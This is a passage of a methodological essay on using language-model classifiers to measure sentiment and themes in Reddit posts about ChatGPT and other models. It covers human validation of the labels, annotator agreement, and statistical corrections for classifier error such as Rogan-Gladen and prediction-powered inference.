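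Emotional themes also grew within other topics. Among posts about ChatGPT's positive impact on someone's life, the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% after it, while the share about productivity stayed near 23%.

Therapy and companionship mostly come up in different posts. Of 2,253 therapy posts and 2,926 companionship posts, only 364 had both labels, though that is far more than the roughly 48 expected by chance. Few people (446) posted about both topics, but this is weaker evidence that the topics are separate, because most people on the forum posted only once.

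A better reason to keep them apart is that the posts differ in what else they mention:

| Also labelled as | All posts | Therapy only | Companionship only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of positive impact | 1.8% | 20% | 4.9% |
| Privacy concerns | 1.6% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Giving ChatGPT a name | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| AI sentience | 1.8% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Recent drop in quality | 3.0% | 1.0% | 6.6% |

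People who write about companionship are more than six times as likely to mention a recent drop in quality as those who write about therapy. Dai and colleagues suggest that companionship is more sensitive to model updates. This makes sense, because a new model can give equally good advice and still feel unfamiliar.

### Posting and using

None of these shares measures how many people use ChatGPT for something. The number of posts about an activity depends on two things:

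posts about an activity = people doing it × chance that each of them posts about it

The chance that a user posts about an activity can change much more than the number of people who do it. If the number of people who program with ChatGPT grew tenfold, but each became thirty times less likely to write about it because it no longer seemed remarkable, posts about programming would fall by two-thirds, roughly the fall on r/ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues treat a theme's share as a sign of what users think is worth posting about, and note that people tend to post about things that are new or that stir strong feelings.

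OpenAI's own data allow a rough comparison. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated classifier to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic, and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 4.2% of messages were about programming and 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection, the category that covers companionship and social-emotional issues.

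On r/ChatGPT the order is reversed. In November 2025, 3.0% of posts were about emotional support or therapy and 1.6% were about programming. The categories and dates don't match exactly, and programmers have other forums. But the comparison fits the idea that people post more about the uses they feel strongly about than about their most frequent ones.

The 1.9% is also easy to misread because it is a share of messages, not people. If 100 users each send 50 messages a week and 1.9% of those messages are emotional, that makes 95 emotional messages. Two people who use ChatGPT for almost nothing else could have sent them all, or 95 people could have sent one each. A small percentage can also be a large number of messages. Harvard Gazette (2025) gives a total of 2.6 billion messages a day, so 1.9% would be about 49 million.

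Surveys count people, and their figures are much higher than OpenAI's. Gizmodo contrasts OpenAI's result with a finding by Common Sense Media, a non-profit, that about one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Both can be true, since the survey was not limited to ChatGPT and, as Harvard Gazette points out, the usage study excluded minors.

The classifier's categories could also understate emotional use. A request for advice on leaving a partner might count as practical guidance, and role-play had its own category, with 0.4% of messages. When someone chats warmly with ChatGPT while it edits their essay, the conversation is categorized as writing.

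Dai and colleagues argue that how often people use a model for something doesn't show how much that use matters to them. Someone may value ten messages sent during a crisis more than a thousand requests to reword an email. They cite as evidence that at least 30% of complaints about GPT-5 in its first week involved emotional engagement. This is a good reason to read the posts alongside the usage data, but the posts still don't show how common emotional use is.

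The rise in therapy posts after GPT-4o probably reflects real growth in emotional use, not just more willingness to talk about it, though use may not have grown by the same factor of four. A shrinking forum can't explain the rise in these posts' share, because total posts would have had to fall by more than three-quarters if the number of therapy posts had stayed constant. Press coverage doesn't explain the start of the rise either, because the earliest articles that Dai and colleagues list on chatbots as therapists date from late 2024, months after the posts began to increase. Dai and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Chowdhury and Garimella of conversations that users had donated to researchers, which found that emotional engagement grew over time.

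### From "I cancelled" to a cancellation

Cancelling a subscription is a useful test case, because it is a definite act that leaves a record. The first problem is deciding which posts report one. Here are four invented posts, judged by a loose question and a strict one:

| Post | Does it mention cancelling a subscription? | Does the author say they have already cancelled their own? |
|---|---|---|
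| "Just cancelled Plus. GPT-5 was the last straw." | Yes | Yes |
| "Bring back 4o by Friday or I'm cancelling." | Yes | No |
| "Everyone I know has cancelled." | Yes | No |
| "How do I cancel before the next payment?" | Yes | No |

The loose question gives a count of four cancellations when there is only one. The same problem occurs with real posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues paraphrase one that says people who cancelled because they expected GPT-4o to be free "got burned". The post describes other people's cancellations, and its author may not have cancelled anything.

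Even a perfect count of first-hand reports doesn't measure how many people cancelled. Suppose that a chatbot has 10 million subscribers, that 400,000 cancel in a normal month and that 200 of them say so on Reddit. In the month after an unpopular release, 800 people say so. That would mean 1.6 million cancellations if people who cancel are as likely to post as before, but still only 400,000 if anger has made them four times as likely to post.

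Daily cancellation counts from the company would separate these two cases. Researchers would also need counts from ordinary months, since some people always leave, and the number of people who came back. They would need data from several releases, because posts and cancellations could rise together once by coincidence. If they rose together after eight or ten releases, posts could serve as a rough indicator of cancellations after later ones.

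Researchers could check claims of cancellation without the company's help by asking people who post them to share a receipt or their account history, much as others have donated their conversations. This would show how often such claims are true, at least among volunteers. A second request three months later would show how many had resubscribed. Counting people who cancelled without posting would still require billing data or a survey of subscribers.

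## Checking the labels against human readers

A sentiment label is easier to check than a claim to have cancelled a subscription, because the evidence is the post itself. Researchers have several people label a sample of posts, measure how much those people agree, and compare the classifier's labels with theirs.

### Running the check

The human readers need a codebook, which is written rules that define each label and settle common borderline cases. For posts about AI, the most important rule is probably what an opinion must be about to count. *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about cities and transport, counted "great video!" as neutral because it gives no opinion of a city. A codebook for posts about Claude would need a similar rule for "great prompt, thanks!"

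The first draft of a codebook is rarely good enough. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, compared one-shot instructions with instructions refined over several rounds, using six tasks from management research. Refinement raised agreement between language models and people, measured by kappa, by 0.1 to 0.5.

Clearer instructions can help human readers agree on labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts for whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.27, but it rose to 0.64 after they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Having seen the texts before may have helped, but most of the recent language models also agreed with them better under the new rules. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the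 instructions had become too complex for them.

The next step is to draw a random sample from the posts the study will analyse, leaving out any that the researchers used while writing the prompt. They should also shuffle the posts so that the dates are mixed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets in eight batches, and their agreement declined over time. If annotators read Reddit posts in date order and their standards slip, the classifier could seem less accurate on posts from later years when only the annotators' labelling has got worse.

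Each person labels the posts alone and without seeing the classifier's answers, because seeing "negative" beside a post can lead them to look for a complaint. It helps if they know the subject. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.1 to 0.4 higher among experts than among crowd workers. In a study by Nakamura and colleagues, 165 crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than recent language models did.

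Giving people some posts twice shows how consistent their labels are. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) covers more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages and collected second labels for about 15% of them, some from the person who labeled the tweet first and some from someone else. If people often change their own answers, no classifier can match them perfectly.

### How many posts to label

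The number of posts depends on which error rate the researchers want to know and how precisely:

posts needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. Suppose researchers expect a classifier to find 85% of positive posts and want to know the true figure to within 5 percentage points. They need 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05², or about 196 posts.

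But all 196 must be posts that people consider positive. If 20% of posts are positive, the researchers need a random sample of about 980. Three people who each spend 30 seconds on each post would need about 25 hours combined, which is modest for a study of several hundred thousand posts.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that 100 to 200 documents are typically enough. A sample of that size can give a rough estimate of overall accuracy. If a classifier gets 82% of 150 random posts right, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. But the sample is too small to estimate the errors for each label, and a chart of positive or negative shares depends on those errors.

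### The 150 Reddit posts

Rahimzadeh and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for each label in their validation sample. These imply the following counts:

| Label | Classifier | People | Both | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 51 | 42 | 40 | 78% | 95% | 0.86 |
| Neutral | 65 | 82 | 61 | 94% | 74% | 0.83 |
| Positive | 34 | 26 | 22 | 65% | 85% | 0.73 |

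The classifier matched the majority of the three people on 123 posts, or 82%. Its weighted F1 was also 0.82, but this hides a weaker result for positive posts because more than half of the weight falls on neutral ones. About one in three of the classifier's labels for positive posts was wrong.

Of the classifier's 27 errors, 21 were posts that people considered neutral and the classifier labelled positive or negative. Four were the reverse, and two confused praise with complaint. No other split fits the totals. The classifier is therefore good at distinguishing positive opinions from negative ones, but it too often labels neutral posts as positive or negative.

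The estimates for positive posts are very imprecise. The classifier found 22 of the 26, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 66% to 94%.

The researchers also balanced the sample using labels from their earlier, simpler prompt instead of drawing it at random. This probably gave them more positive posts than a random sample of the same size would have, but it underrepresents posts that the simpler prompt missed.

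Checking equal numbers of posts from each predicted label can overstate the share of positive posts that a classifier finds. Suppose the simpler prompt labels 2,000 of 10,000 posts positive, and half of them really are. It labels another 5,000 neutral, but 4% of those, or 200, are really positive. If the remaining 3,000 include no positive posts, the prompt has found 1,000 of 1,200, or 83%. A sample of 50 posts from each label would contain about 25 positive posts from the first group and two from the second, so the prompt would seem to have found 25 of 27, or 93%.

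The final prompt ran on the same language model, so it probably misses some of the same posts. Researchers can undo the distortion by weighting each group by its size in the full dataset, and they need to do so before using the error rates to correct published shares.

The sampling could also have made the classifier look worse than it is. The simpler prompt wrongly labeled many of these posts positive, so the sample may be harder to classify than average. The net effect is unclear.

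The researchers don't say whether they let the annotators see the classifier's labels, or whether they revised the prompt after looking at the classifier's mistakes on these 150 posts. Either would make the 82% too high.

### Comparing a classifier with people

Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of the three Reddit annotators was 0.67, 0.68 and 0.77. The counts above give an alpha of 0.71 between the classifier and the majority label. A majority vote is easier to agree with than an individual annotator because it cancels out some individual mistakes, so this result doesn't show that the classifier is as good as a person.

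*Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment* (Weigle, 2026), a small experiment, compared how six people, three sentiment tools (VADER, Twitter-roBERTa and TextBlob) and three language models labelled 100 tweets. One of the language models was gpt-oss-120b, which also labelled the Reddit posts. Agreement among the six people was only "fair", the conventional term for a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. Twitter-roBERTa matched the people's labels more closely than the other two tools and all three language models did.

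*A Battle of Opinions* (Jayanetti, 2025), a blog post from the same research group, gives detailed figures for what appear to be the same tweets but leaves out the language models. The average kappa was 0.38 between two people and 0.53 between Twitter-roBERTa and one person. Between Twitter-roBERTa and the majority of the six people, it was 0.73. Twitter-roBERTa's labels were the same in both of its comparisons, so the entire increase from 0.53 to 0.73 came from replacing individuals with their majority.

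*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) makes a similar comparison. Three people labelled 2,700 tweets without seeing GPT-5's labels. GPT-5's agreement with their majority was 0.80, compared with 0.67 to 0.71 among the people, and the paper concludes that GPT-5 is nearly as reliable as a human. That may be true, but GPT-5 had an advantage because it was compared with the majority, while the people were compared with one another. The task also had no neutral label, so it could not produce the kind of error that was most common in the Reddit sample.

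A fairer method is to leave out one person at a time and check whether that person or the classifier agrees better with the others. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a formal statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. They tried six models on ten datasets and found that models can sometimes replace the annotators.

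Twitter-roBERTa's labels agreed more closely with those of the six people than any one person's did with those of the other five. Its average kappa was 0.53, and the highest average for a person was 0.46.

This doesn't mean that release studies should switch to Twitter-roBERTa. Jayanetti found the tweets by searching for "Site C, Khayelitsha", as part of a project on safety in a South African township. And Twitter-roBERTa labels a tweet's tone, whereas a release study needs to measure sentiment toward a particular model.

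It has also done less well on tweets about AI. Koonchanok and colleagues compared it with human labels on 1,000 tweets about ChatGPT and found that it labelled too many tweets positive and too few negative. A multilingual classifier called XLM-T had the same bias to a smaller degree. A classifier's accuracy on one subject is weak evidence of its accuracy on another, so people have to label posts about AI to find out how well it handles them.

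### Whether a post has one right label

Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single right label. They took 14 yes-or-no labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or contains moral rhetoric, from published political science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled 100 texts for each task using the same codebook.

They then held out one person at a time and compared each model's labels with that person's. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the average model matched the held-out person on 89% of the texts where the other two people agreed, but on 66% of those where they disagreed. On the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

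When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the held-out third person's answer is always the majority answer. The lower figures therefore mean that the models matched the majority on about two-thirds of the texts that divided people, compared with half for random guessing.

The models also disagreed more with each other on these texts. The researchers measured disagreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the proportion of models answering yes. In the seven more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where people were unanimous and 0.25 where they were split. The higher figure is about what an 11-to-2 vote among the 13 models would give.

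The three researchers agreed least on the task closest to sentiment, which was judging whether political texts used emotive rhetoric. Any two of them agreed 53% of the time, no better than chance. They had no training and had deliberately not discussed difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have done better.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a person and a model disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong. Their evidence supports that, but it doesn't show that both answers are reasonable, because people and models could find the same text hard and both get it wrong. Someone who posts "Great job, OpenAI" sarcastically means it as criticism, even if every reader takes it as praise. But "GPT-5 is fine, I guess" may not express a definite opinion, and whether it counts as positive or neutral depends on the codebook.

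Agreement with human readers can understate or overstate a classifier's accuracy. If the majority label and the classifier are each right about 90% of posts and their errors are unrelated, they would agree on only about 82% of posts, the rate found in the Reddit check, and the classifier would be better than it looked. If sarcasm fools both of them on the same posts, they would agree more often and the classifier would be worse than it looked. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues reject the usual assumption that human coding is the standard a model should match, and had experts judge human and machine coding blind.

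When people disagree about a post's sentiment, they usually disagree about whether it expresses an opinion, and rarely about whether that opinion is positive or negative. In *NEPSEE* (2026), two people labelled 4,943 sentences from Nepali tweets on a five-point scale. They chose the same point for 49.5% of the sentences, and one chose positive while the other chose negative for only 2.4%. One of them labelled 29.5% of the sentences neutral, and the other 45%.

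A published level such as the 42% neutral share on Reddit therefore depends heavily on how the annotator separates neutral from non-neutral posts. A change in that share is more trustworthy than the level itself if the annotator applies the same standard throughout.

Researchers sometimes delete disputed posts. *NEPSEE* dropped 1,704 sentences, about a third, because the two people labelling them disagreed on whether they were positive, neutral or negative. This produces a cleaner test set, but a classifier's score on it is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles posts that people find difficult.

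*Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) handles disputed posts better by keeping them and reporting their results separately. Its three annotators were unanimous on 62.7% of the 1,354 posts but on only 48% of those from YouTube, so deleting the disputed posts would also have changed the mix of platforms.

Nakamura and colleagues propose counting disputed texts both ways. If 30% of posts are clearly negative and another 15% are disputed, the negative share is between 30% and 45%. This range reflects the disagreement, but at 15 points it is wider than the 10.3-point rise in negative posts that followed GPT-5. To detect changes of that size, researchers would need a codebook that leaves fewer posts in dispute, or good reason to think that readers would resolve the disputed posts the same way before and after the release.

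### Accuracy that changes over time

A classifier that passes a check on posts from 2023 may do worse on posts from 2025, because people now use new slang to write about new models. For example, "4o won't stop glazing me" is a complaint about flattery, but a classifier that wasn't trained on the slang could easily label it neutral.

A decline in the classifier's accuracy can look like a change in opinion. Suppose 40% of posts are negative in each of two years, and the classifier wrongly labels 10% of the other posts negative in both. If it finds 95% of negative posts in the first year and 85% in the second, the negative share will seem to fall from 44% to 40%.

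Rahimzadeh and colleagues don't publish error rates by year, so the size of this effect in their data is unknown. It probably can't explain the rise in the share of posts about OpenAI's models labelled negative, from 27% to 46%. In the 150-post sample, the classifier found 95% of negative posts and wrongly labelled 10% of the others as negative. At those rates, a measured share of 27% implies that about 20% of posts were really negative. If the true share had stayed at 20%, the classifier would have had to wrongly label 34% of the other posts to produce the later figure of 46%. This is possible, but people reading a few hundred posts from each period would almost certainly notice such an increase in errors.

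Smaller declines are harder to detect. Researchers need about 140 negative posts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85%. If 38% of posts are negative, they need to label roughly 370 random posts per period. The Reddit sample has 42 negative posts across all three years.

Cheng and colleagues point out that when a company replaces the model a study uses for labelling, the new one may behave differently. A study that adds new releases every few months could therefore show what looks like a sudden change in opinion on the day its labelling model was updated. Using an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b avoids this. Researchers who use a company's hosted model can save a few hundred old posts with human labels and run them through the model again after each update.

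### Models labelling posts about their makers

Rahimzadeh and colleagues labelled posts about OpenAI and its competitors using gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI made. Dai and colleagues also used an OpenAI model to assign themes to posts about ChatGPT. A model could label posts about its maker too favourably because of its training, or too harshly because its developers tried too hard to prevent favouritism. A company's reputation in the training data could also skew the labels, whoever made the model.

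By late 2025, 46% of Reddit posts about OpenAI's models were labelled negative, compared with 27% for Anthropic's. These results don't look like favouritism toward OpenAI. The real gap was larger if the classifier was lenient toward OpenAI, and smaller if it was harsh. A constant bias in either direction would affect comparisons between companies much more than changes in one company's share of negative posts over time.

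Rahimzadeh and colleagues don't publish error rates by company either, so nobody can tell from their figures whether the classifier treated posts about OpenAI differently. Researchers could find out by having people label several hundred posts about each company without seeing the classifier's labels. They could also relabel the posts with a model from another maker. This needn't reduce accuracy, since Cheng and colleagues found that whenever a closed model performed best on a task, at least one open-weight model was not detectably worse. But agreement between two models wouldn't rule out a bias that both had learned from similar training data. Weigle found substantial agreement among the three language models in that experiment, even though a different classifier matched the human labels more closely.

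Swapping the names in real posts would test for bias more directly. Researchers could change "Claude keeps forgetting my instructions" to "ChatGPT keeps forgetting my instructions" and have the classifier label both versions. They would have to leave out posts where other details identify the company, such as the name of a subscription plan. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the label is more favourable for the ChatGPT version in 40 and for the Claude version in 10. The classifier would then favour ChatGPT in a net 3% of posts. Differences between the people who post about each product couldn't explain this, because only the name changes within each pair.

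## Correcting shares for classifier error

A classifier can be right about most posts and still give a wrong share, because false positives and false negatives rarely cancel out. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are negative, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of the negative posts and 90% of the others. It finds 900 of the negative posts but also labels 900 of the others negative, so it reports a negative share of 18% instead of 10%.

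Sometimes a classifier's errors cancel by luck. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested the open language model Zephyr on tweets, 43.0% of which were hate speech. Zephyr also labeled 43.0% of them as hateful, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the rest. With the same error rates, it would flag 28% of a collection in which only 10% of tweets were hateful.

### The Rogan-Gladen formula

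Researchers who know a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards to the true share. A post labelled negative is either a negative post that the classifier caught or another post that it mislabelled, so:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Grouping the terms that contain the true share gives:

observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

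Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that grade other models' answers.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues report raw shares of 38% negative and 20% positive. The corrected figures below are new calculations from the counts in their 150-post check, not results from their paper. For negative posts, sensitivity was 40/42 (0.952) and specificity 97/108 (0.898):

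(0.38 + 0.898 − 1) ÷ (0.952 + 0.898 − 1) = 0.278 ÷ 0.850 = 0.327

For positive posts, sensitivity was 22/26 (0.846) and specificity 112/124 (0.903):

(0.20 + 0.903 − 1) ÷ (0.846 + 0.903 − 1) = 0.103 ÷ 0.749 = 0.138

After correction, about 33% of the posts are negative and 14% are positive. More than half are neutral, compared with 42% before correction. Negative posts still outnumber positive ones, by 2.4 to 1 instead of 1.9 to 1.

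The correction can lower or raise a share. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, a post on the job site's engineering blog, derives the threshold between the two. With the Reddit error rates, the correction lowers any observed negative share below 68% and raises any above that.

The same post gives an approximate formula for the uncertainty:

variance of true share ≈ [V(observed) + true² × V(sensitivity) + (1 − true)² × V(specificity)] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

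Each V is the rate × (1 − rate) ÷ the number of posts used to estimate that rate. The formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about 28% to 38% for the negative share and 7% to 20% for the positive share. These are far wider than the usual margin of error, which is based only on the posts that the classifier labelled. That margin would be about ±0.2 points for 185,181 Reddit posts, and it is ±0.15 points for the positive share in the health-AI study. More posts would shrink the margin but would not reduce the classifier's errors.

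About three-quarters of the variance in the negative share comes from the specificity estimate, so checking more non-negative posts by hand would help most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to allocate human labels that shortens the interval.

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it becomes unstable when that value is small. In simulations by Indeed, estimates from a classifier with a value of 0.8 stayed close to the truth even with a small validation sample, while those from a classifier with a value of 0.1 were still widely spread after 1,000 human labels. In a real case with a value of 0.51 and about 100 human labels, the correction raised a share from 56.4% to 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%.

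Rare labels are especially sensitive to false positives. The share of r/ChatGPT posts classified as being about emotional support or therapy rose about fourfold, from 0.7% to 3.0%. If the classifier found 90% of such posts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of all others, the true shares would be 0.2% and 2.8%, a twelvefold increase. A false-positive rate above 0.7% would make the first corrected share negative, which is impossible.

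The Reddit corrections are also uncertain because the 150 posts were not a random sample. They probably include too many posts that the classifier wrongly labels positive. If the classifier's false-positive rate in the full dataset were 5%, rather than the 9.7% in the sample, the corrected positive share would be 19% instead of 14%.

### Correcting by precision

Another method starts from the labels and asks how many of the posts behind each one are truly negative. In the Reddit check, 40 of the 51 posts labelled negative deserved the label, and so did 2 of the 99 others. Applying those fractions to the full dataset gives:

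0.38 × 40/51 + 0.62 × 2/99 = 0.298 + 0.013 = 0.311

This puts the negative share at about 31%, compared with 33% from the Rogan-Gladen formula, and the positive share at about 16%, compared with 14%.

The two methods differ in what they assume stays the same between the checked posts and the full dataset, as Wu and Resnick (2024) explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. The Rogan-Gladen formula assumes stable sensitivity and specificity, so the classifier finds the same fraction of negative posts however many there are. The other method assumes what Wu and Resnick call a stable calibration curve, meaning that a post labelled negative is equally likely to be negative in both sets.

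The two assumptions can't both hold if the true share changes. In the Reddit sample, 28% of posts were negative and the classifier's precision was 78%. If half the posts had been negative and the sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, precision would have been 90%, because the classifier would have had more negative posts to find and fewer others to mislabel as negative.

The choice depends partly on what determines the true label. In Wu and Resnick's example, a reviewer decides whether to recommend a product before writing the review, which favours assuming stable sensitivity and specificity. Whether other people find the review helpful depends on its words, which is closer to the second assumption, though that assumption also requires posts with the same classifier score to be similar in both sets.

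Sentiment toward a model looks like the first case, since people usually have an opinion before they post it. But the human labels record how readers interpreted the words, so the second case arguably applies too, and it is sensible to report both.

Accurate classifiers make the choice less important. Wu and Resnick simulated a strong and a weak classifier, using versions of the two methods that work with scores instead of yes-or-no labels:

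| What stays stable | Classifier | True share | Assuming stable sensitivity and specificity | Assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

With the strong classifier, the wrong assumption caused an error of 3 to 7 points. With the weak one, it made the estimate useless.

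Wu and Resnick also warn against estimating sensitivity and specificity directly from a sample chosen by classifier output. Reweighting the Reddit sample to avoid this would require the human labels broken down by the earlier prompt's labels, and the share of each earlier label in the full dataset.

### Corrected changes

Release studies are more interested in changes than in levels, and changes are easier to correct if the error rates are constant. The false-positive term is then the same before and after, so it drops out:

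true change = measured change ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Dividing the measured 10.3-point rise in negative posts after GPT-5 by 0.851 gives a corrected rise of about 12.1 points. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) calls this division the classic remedy when classification errors shrink an effect.

The precision method instead shrinks the change, from 10.3 points to 7.9, because it multiplies it by the difference between the two fractions (40/51 − 2/99, or 0.764). So the rise is large under either assumption, though it could be anywhere from about 8 to 12 points.

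If the error rates are the same in both periods, the interval around the 12.1-point difference runs from about 10 to 14 points. It is narrower than the interval for the level because an error in the estimated false-positive rate affects both periods equally.

A classifier's error rates may change after a release. Suppose that 32.7% of posts are truly negative both before and after, but the false-positive rate rises by 5 percentage points, perhaps because the release brings many requests for help that the classifier mistakes for complaints. The false positives come from the other 67.3% of posts, so the measured negative share would rise by 0.05 × 67.3, or about 3.4 points. With as many posts as there were around GPT-5, that rise would be statistically significant even though the true share hadn't changed, because a significance test only measures whether the labels changed.

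A rise of 3.4 points is larger than some of the published changes. After GPT-4.1, for example, the negative share fell by a statistically significant 2.5 points, which a modest drop in false positives could explain. Classifier error is less likely to explain the 10.3-point change after GPT-5, because the false-positive rate would have had to rise from 10% to about 25% to produce all of it.

Researchers can allow for changing error rates by checking a separate sample from each period, but the result is much less precise. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used separate samples in the same way for two conditions in an evaluation of language models. The automatic scores for the two conditions differed by 11.3 points. Correcting each condition separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so the paper concludes that the corrected result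 can't support a headline claim.

For GPT-5, if researchers had checked 150 posts from each period and found the same error rates in both, the corrected rise would still be 12.1 points, but the interval would run from about 5 to 20 points. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would require checking around 1,300 posts per period.

### Combining human and model labels

Newer methods use the human labels to correct the model's result directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The simplest is prediction-powered inference, which has three steps:

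1. Calculate the share of all posts that the model labels negative.
2. Have people label a random sample of those posts, and subtract the model's negative share in the sample from the human one.
3. Add that difference to the result of step 1.

In the Reddit check, people labelled 28% of the sample negative and the classifier labelled 34% negative, 6 points more. If the sample had been random, the corrected estimate would be 38% minus 6 points, or 32%.

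The third step works only if the sample represents the posts being measured. Those 6 points are the net effect of 11 false positives and 2 misses among 150 posts. If half of the posts were negative, the same error rates would produce a net excess of only 2.7 points, and subtracting 6 would overcorrect. A sample from 2023 is therefore a poor basis for correcting a share from 2025.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the model's labels count. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it as:

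estimate = human share in sample + λ × (model's share of all posts − model's share in sample)

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. Researchers choose the λ that gives the smallest variance. For the Reddit negative label, that λ is about 0.76 and the estimated share is 31.1%, the same as with the precision method. The two methods are mathematically equivalent for a yes-or-no label when the full dataset is much larger than the sample.

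| Method | Negative | Positive | Neutral (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shares | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 32.7% | 13.8% | 53.5% |
| Precision, or PPI++ | 31.1% | 15.7% | 53.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 32.0% | 14.7% | 53.3% |

The corrected figures are closer to each other than to the raw ones, but they all depend on the same 150 posts, so their closeness is not independent confirmation.

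Model labels are sometimes too inaccurate to add much to human labels. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) combined models' predictions of experimental results with a tenth of the human data. Ordinary prediction-powered inference had a mean error of 0.184, compared with 0.151 for the human data alone. Choosing λ, the weight on the models' predictions, from the data reduced the error to 0.150, but the median λ was only 0.11, so the predictions were barely used. Labelling a post should be easier than predicting how people will behave, because the evidence is in the text.

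Design-based supervised learning is a more general method that also works in regressions, where researchers want to relate a label to other facts about a post. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, describe four steps:

1. Choose posts for human labelling at random, with a known probability for each post, and divide all the posts into groups.
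2. For each group, train a prediction model on the human-labelled posts outside it. The model uses the language model's label and any other useful information to predict the human label.
3. Give every post in the group a corrected value, called a pseudo-outcome.
4. Use those values in the analysis as if they were the true labels.

The formula for the third step is:

pseudo-outcome = prediction + (1 if a person labelled the post, otherwise 0) ÷ probability of human labelling × (human label − prediction)

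Suppose people label one post in 20, and the classifier gives a certain kind of post an 80% chance of being negative. An unlabeled post of that kind gets a value of 0.8. A labeled one gets 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.8 if it is negative, and 0.8 − 20 × 0.8 = −15.2 if it isn't. These values make no sense for individual posts, but their average is right. If only 60% of such posts are negative, the values average 0.6, even though the classifier predicted 0.8.

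To measure a change, researchers would subtract the average pseudo-outcome before the release from the average after it. The result is unbiased even if the classifier makes different errors in the two periods, as long as the human-labeled sample covers both. The method therefore suits release studies well, although it can't correct errors in the human labels.

Egami and colleagues show how badly uncorrected labels can perform. In a simulated regression with 90% accurate labels, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time. They also estimated label shares in 17 real datasets using Flan-UL2, an older language model, and 100 human labels per dataset. These are three of the results:

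| Task | Model's accuracy | Bias of raw share (points) | Typical error, human labels only (points) | Typical error, corrected (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

For misinformation, adding the model's labels reduced the error by about as much as labelling 135 posts by hand instead of 100. For toxicity, it helped only about as much as labelling four extra posts by hand.

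### When the mix of posts changes

A classifier may classify some kinds of post more accurately than others, so its overall error rates can change when the mix of posts does. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard corrections then fail, because they assume that error rates carry over from one population to another. Their solution is multicalibration, which makes a model's probabilities accurate within different kinds of input as well as overall.

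For example, suppose that 60% of the help requests that a classifier labels negative are truly negative, compared with 95% of the opinion posts. Before a release, the posts labelled negative are half help requests and half opinion posts, so 77.5% are truly negative. Afterwards, opinion posts make up 80% of them, so 88% are truly negative. If the classifier labels 4,000 posts negative after the release, a single correction using the earlier 77.5% rate would estimate that 3,100 are truly negative, when the correct number is 3,520. A multicalibrated model would use 60% and 95% for the two kinds of post and get the right total.

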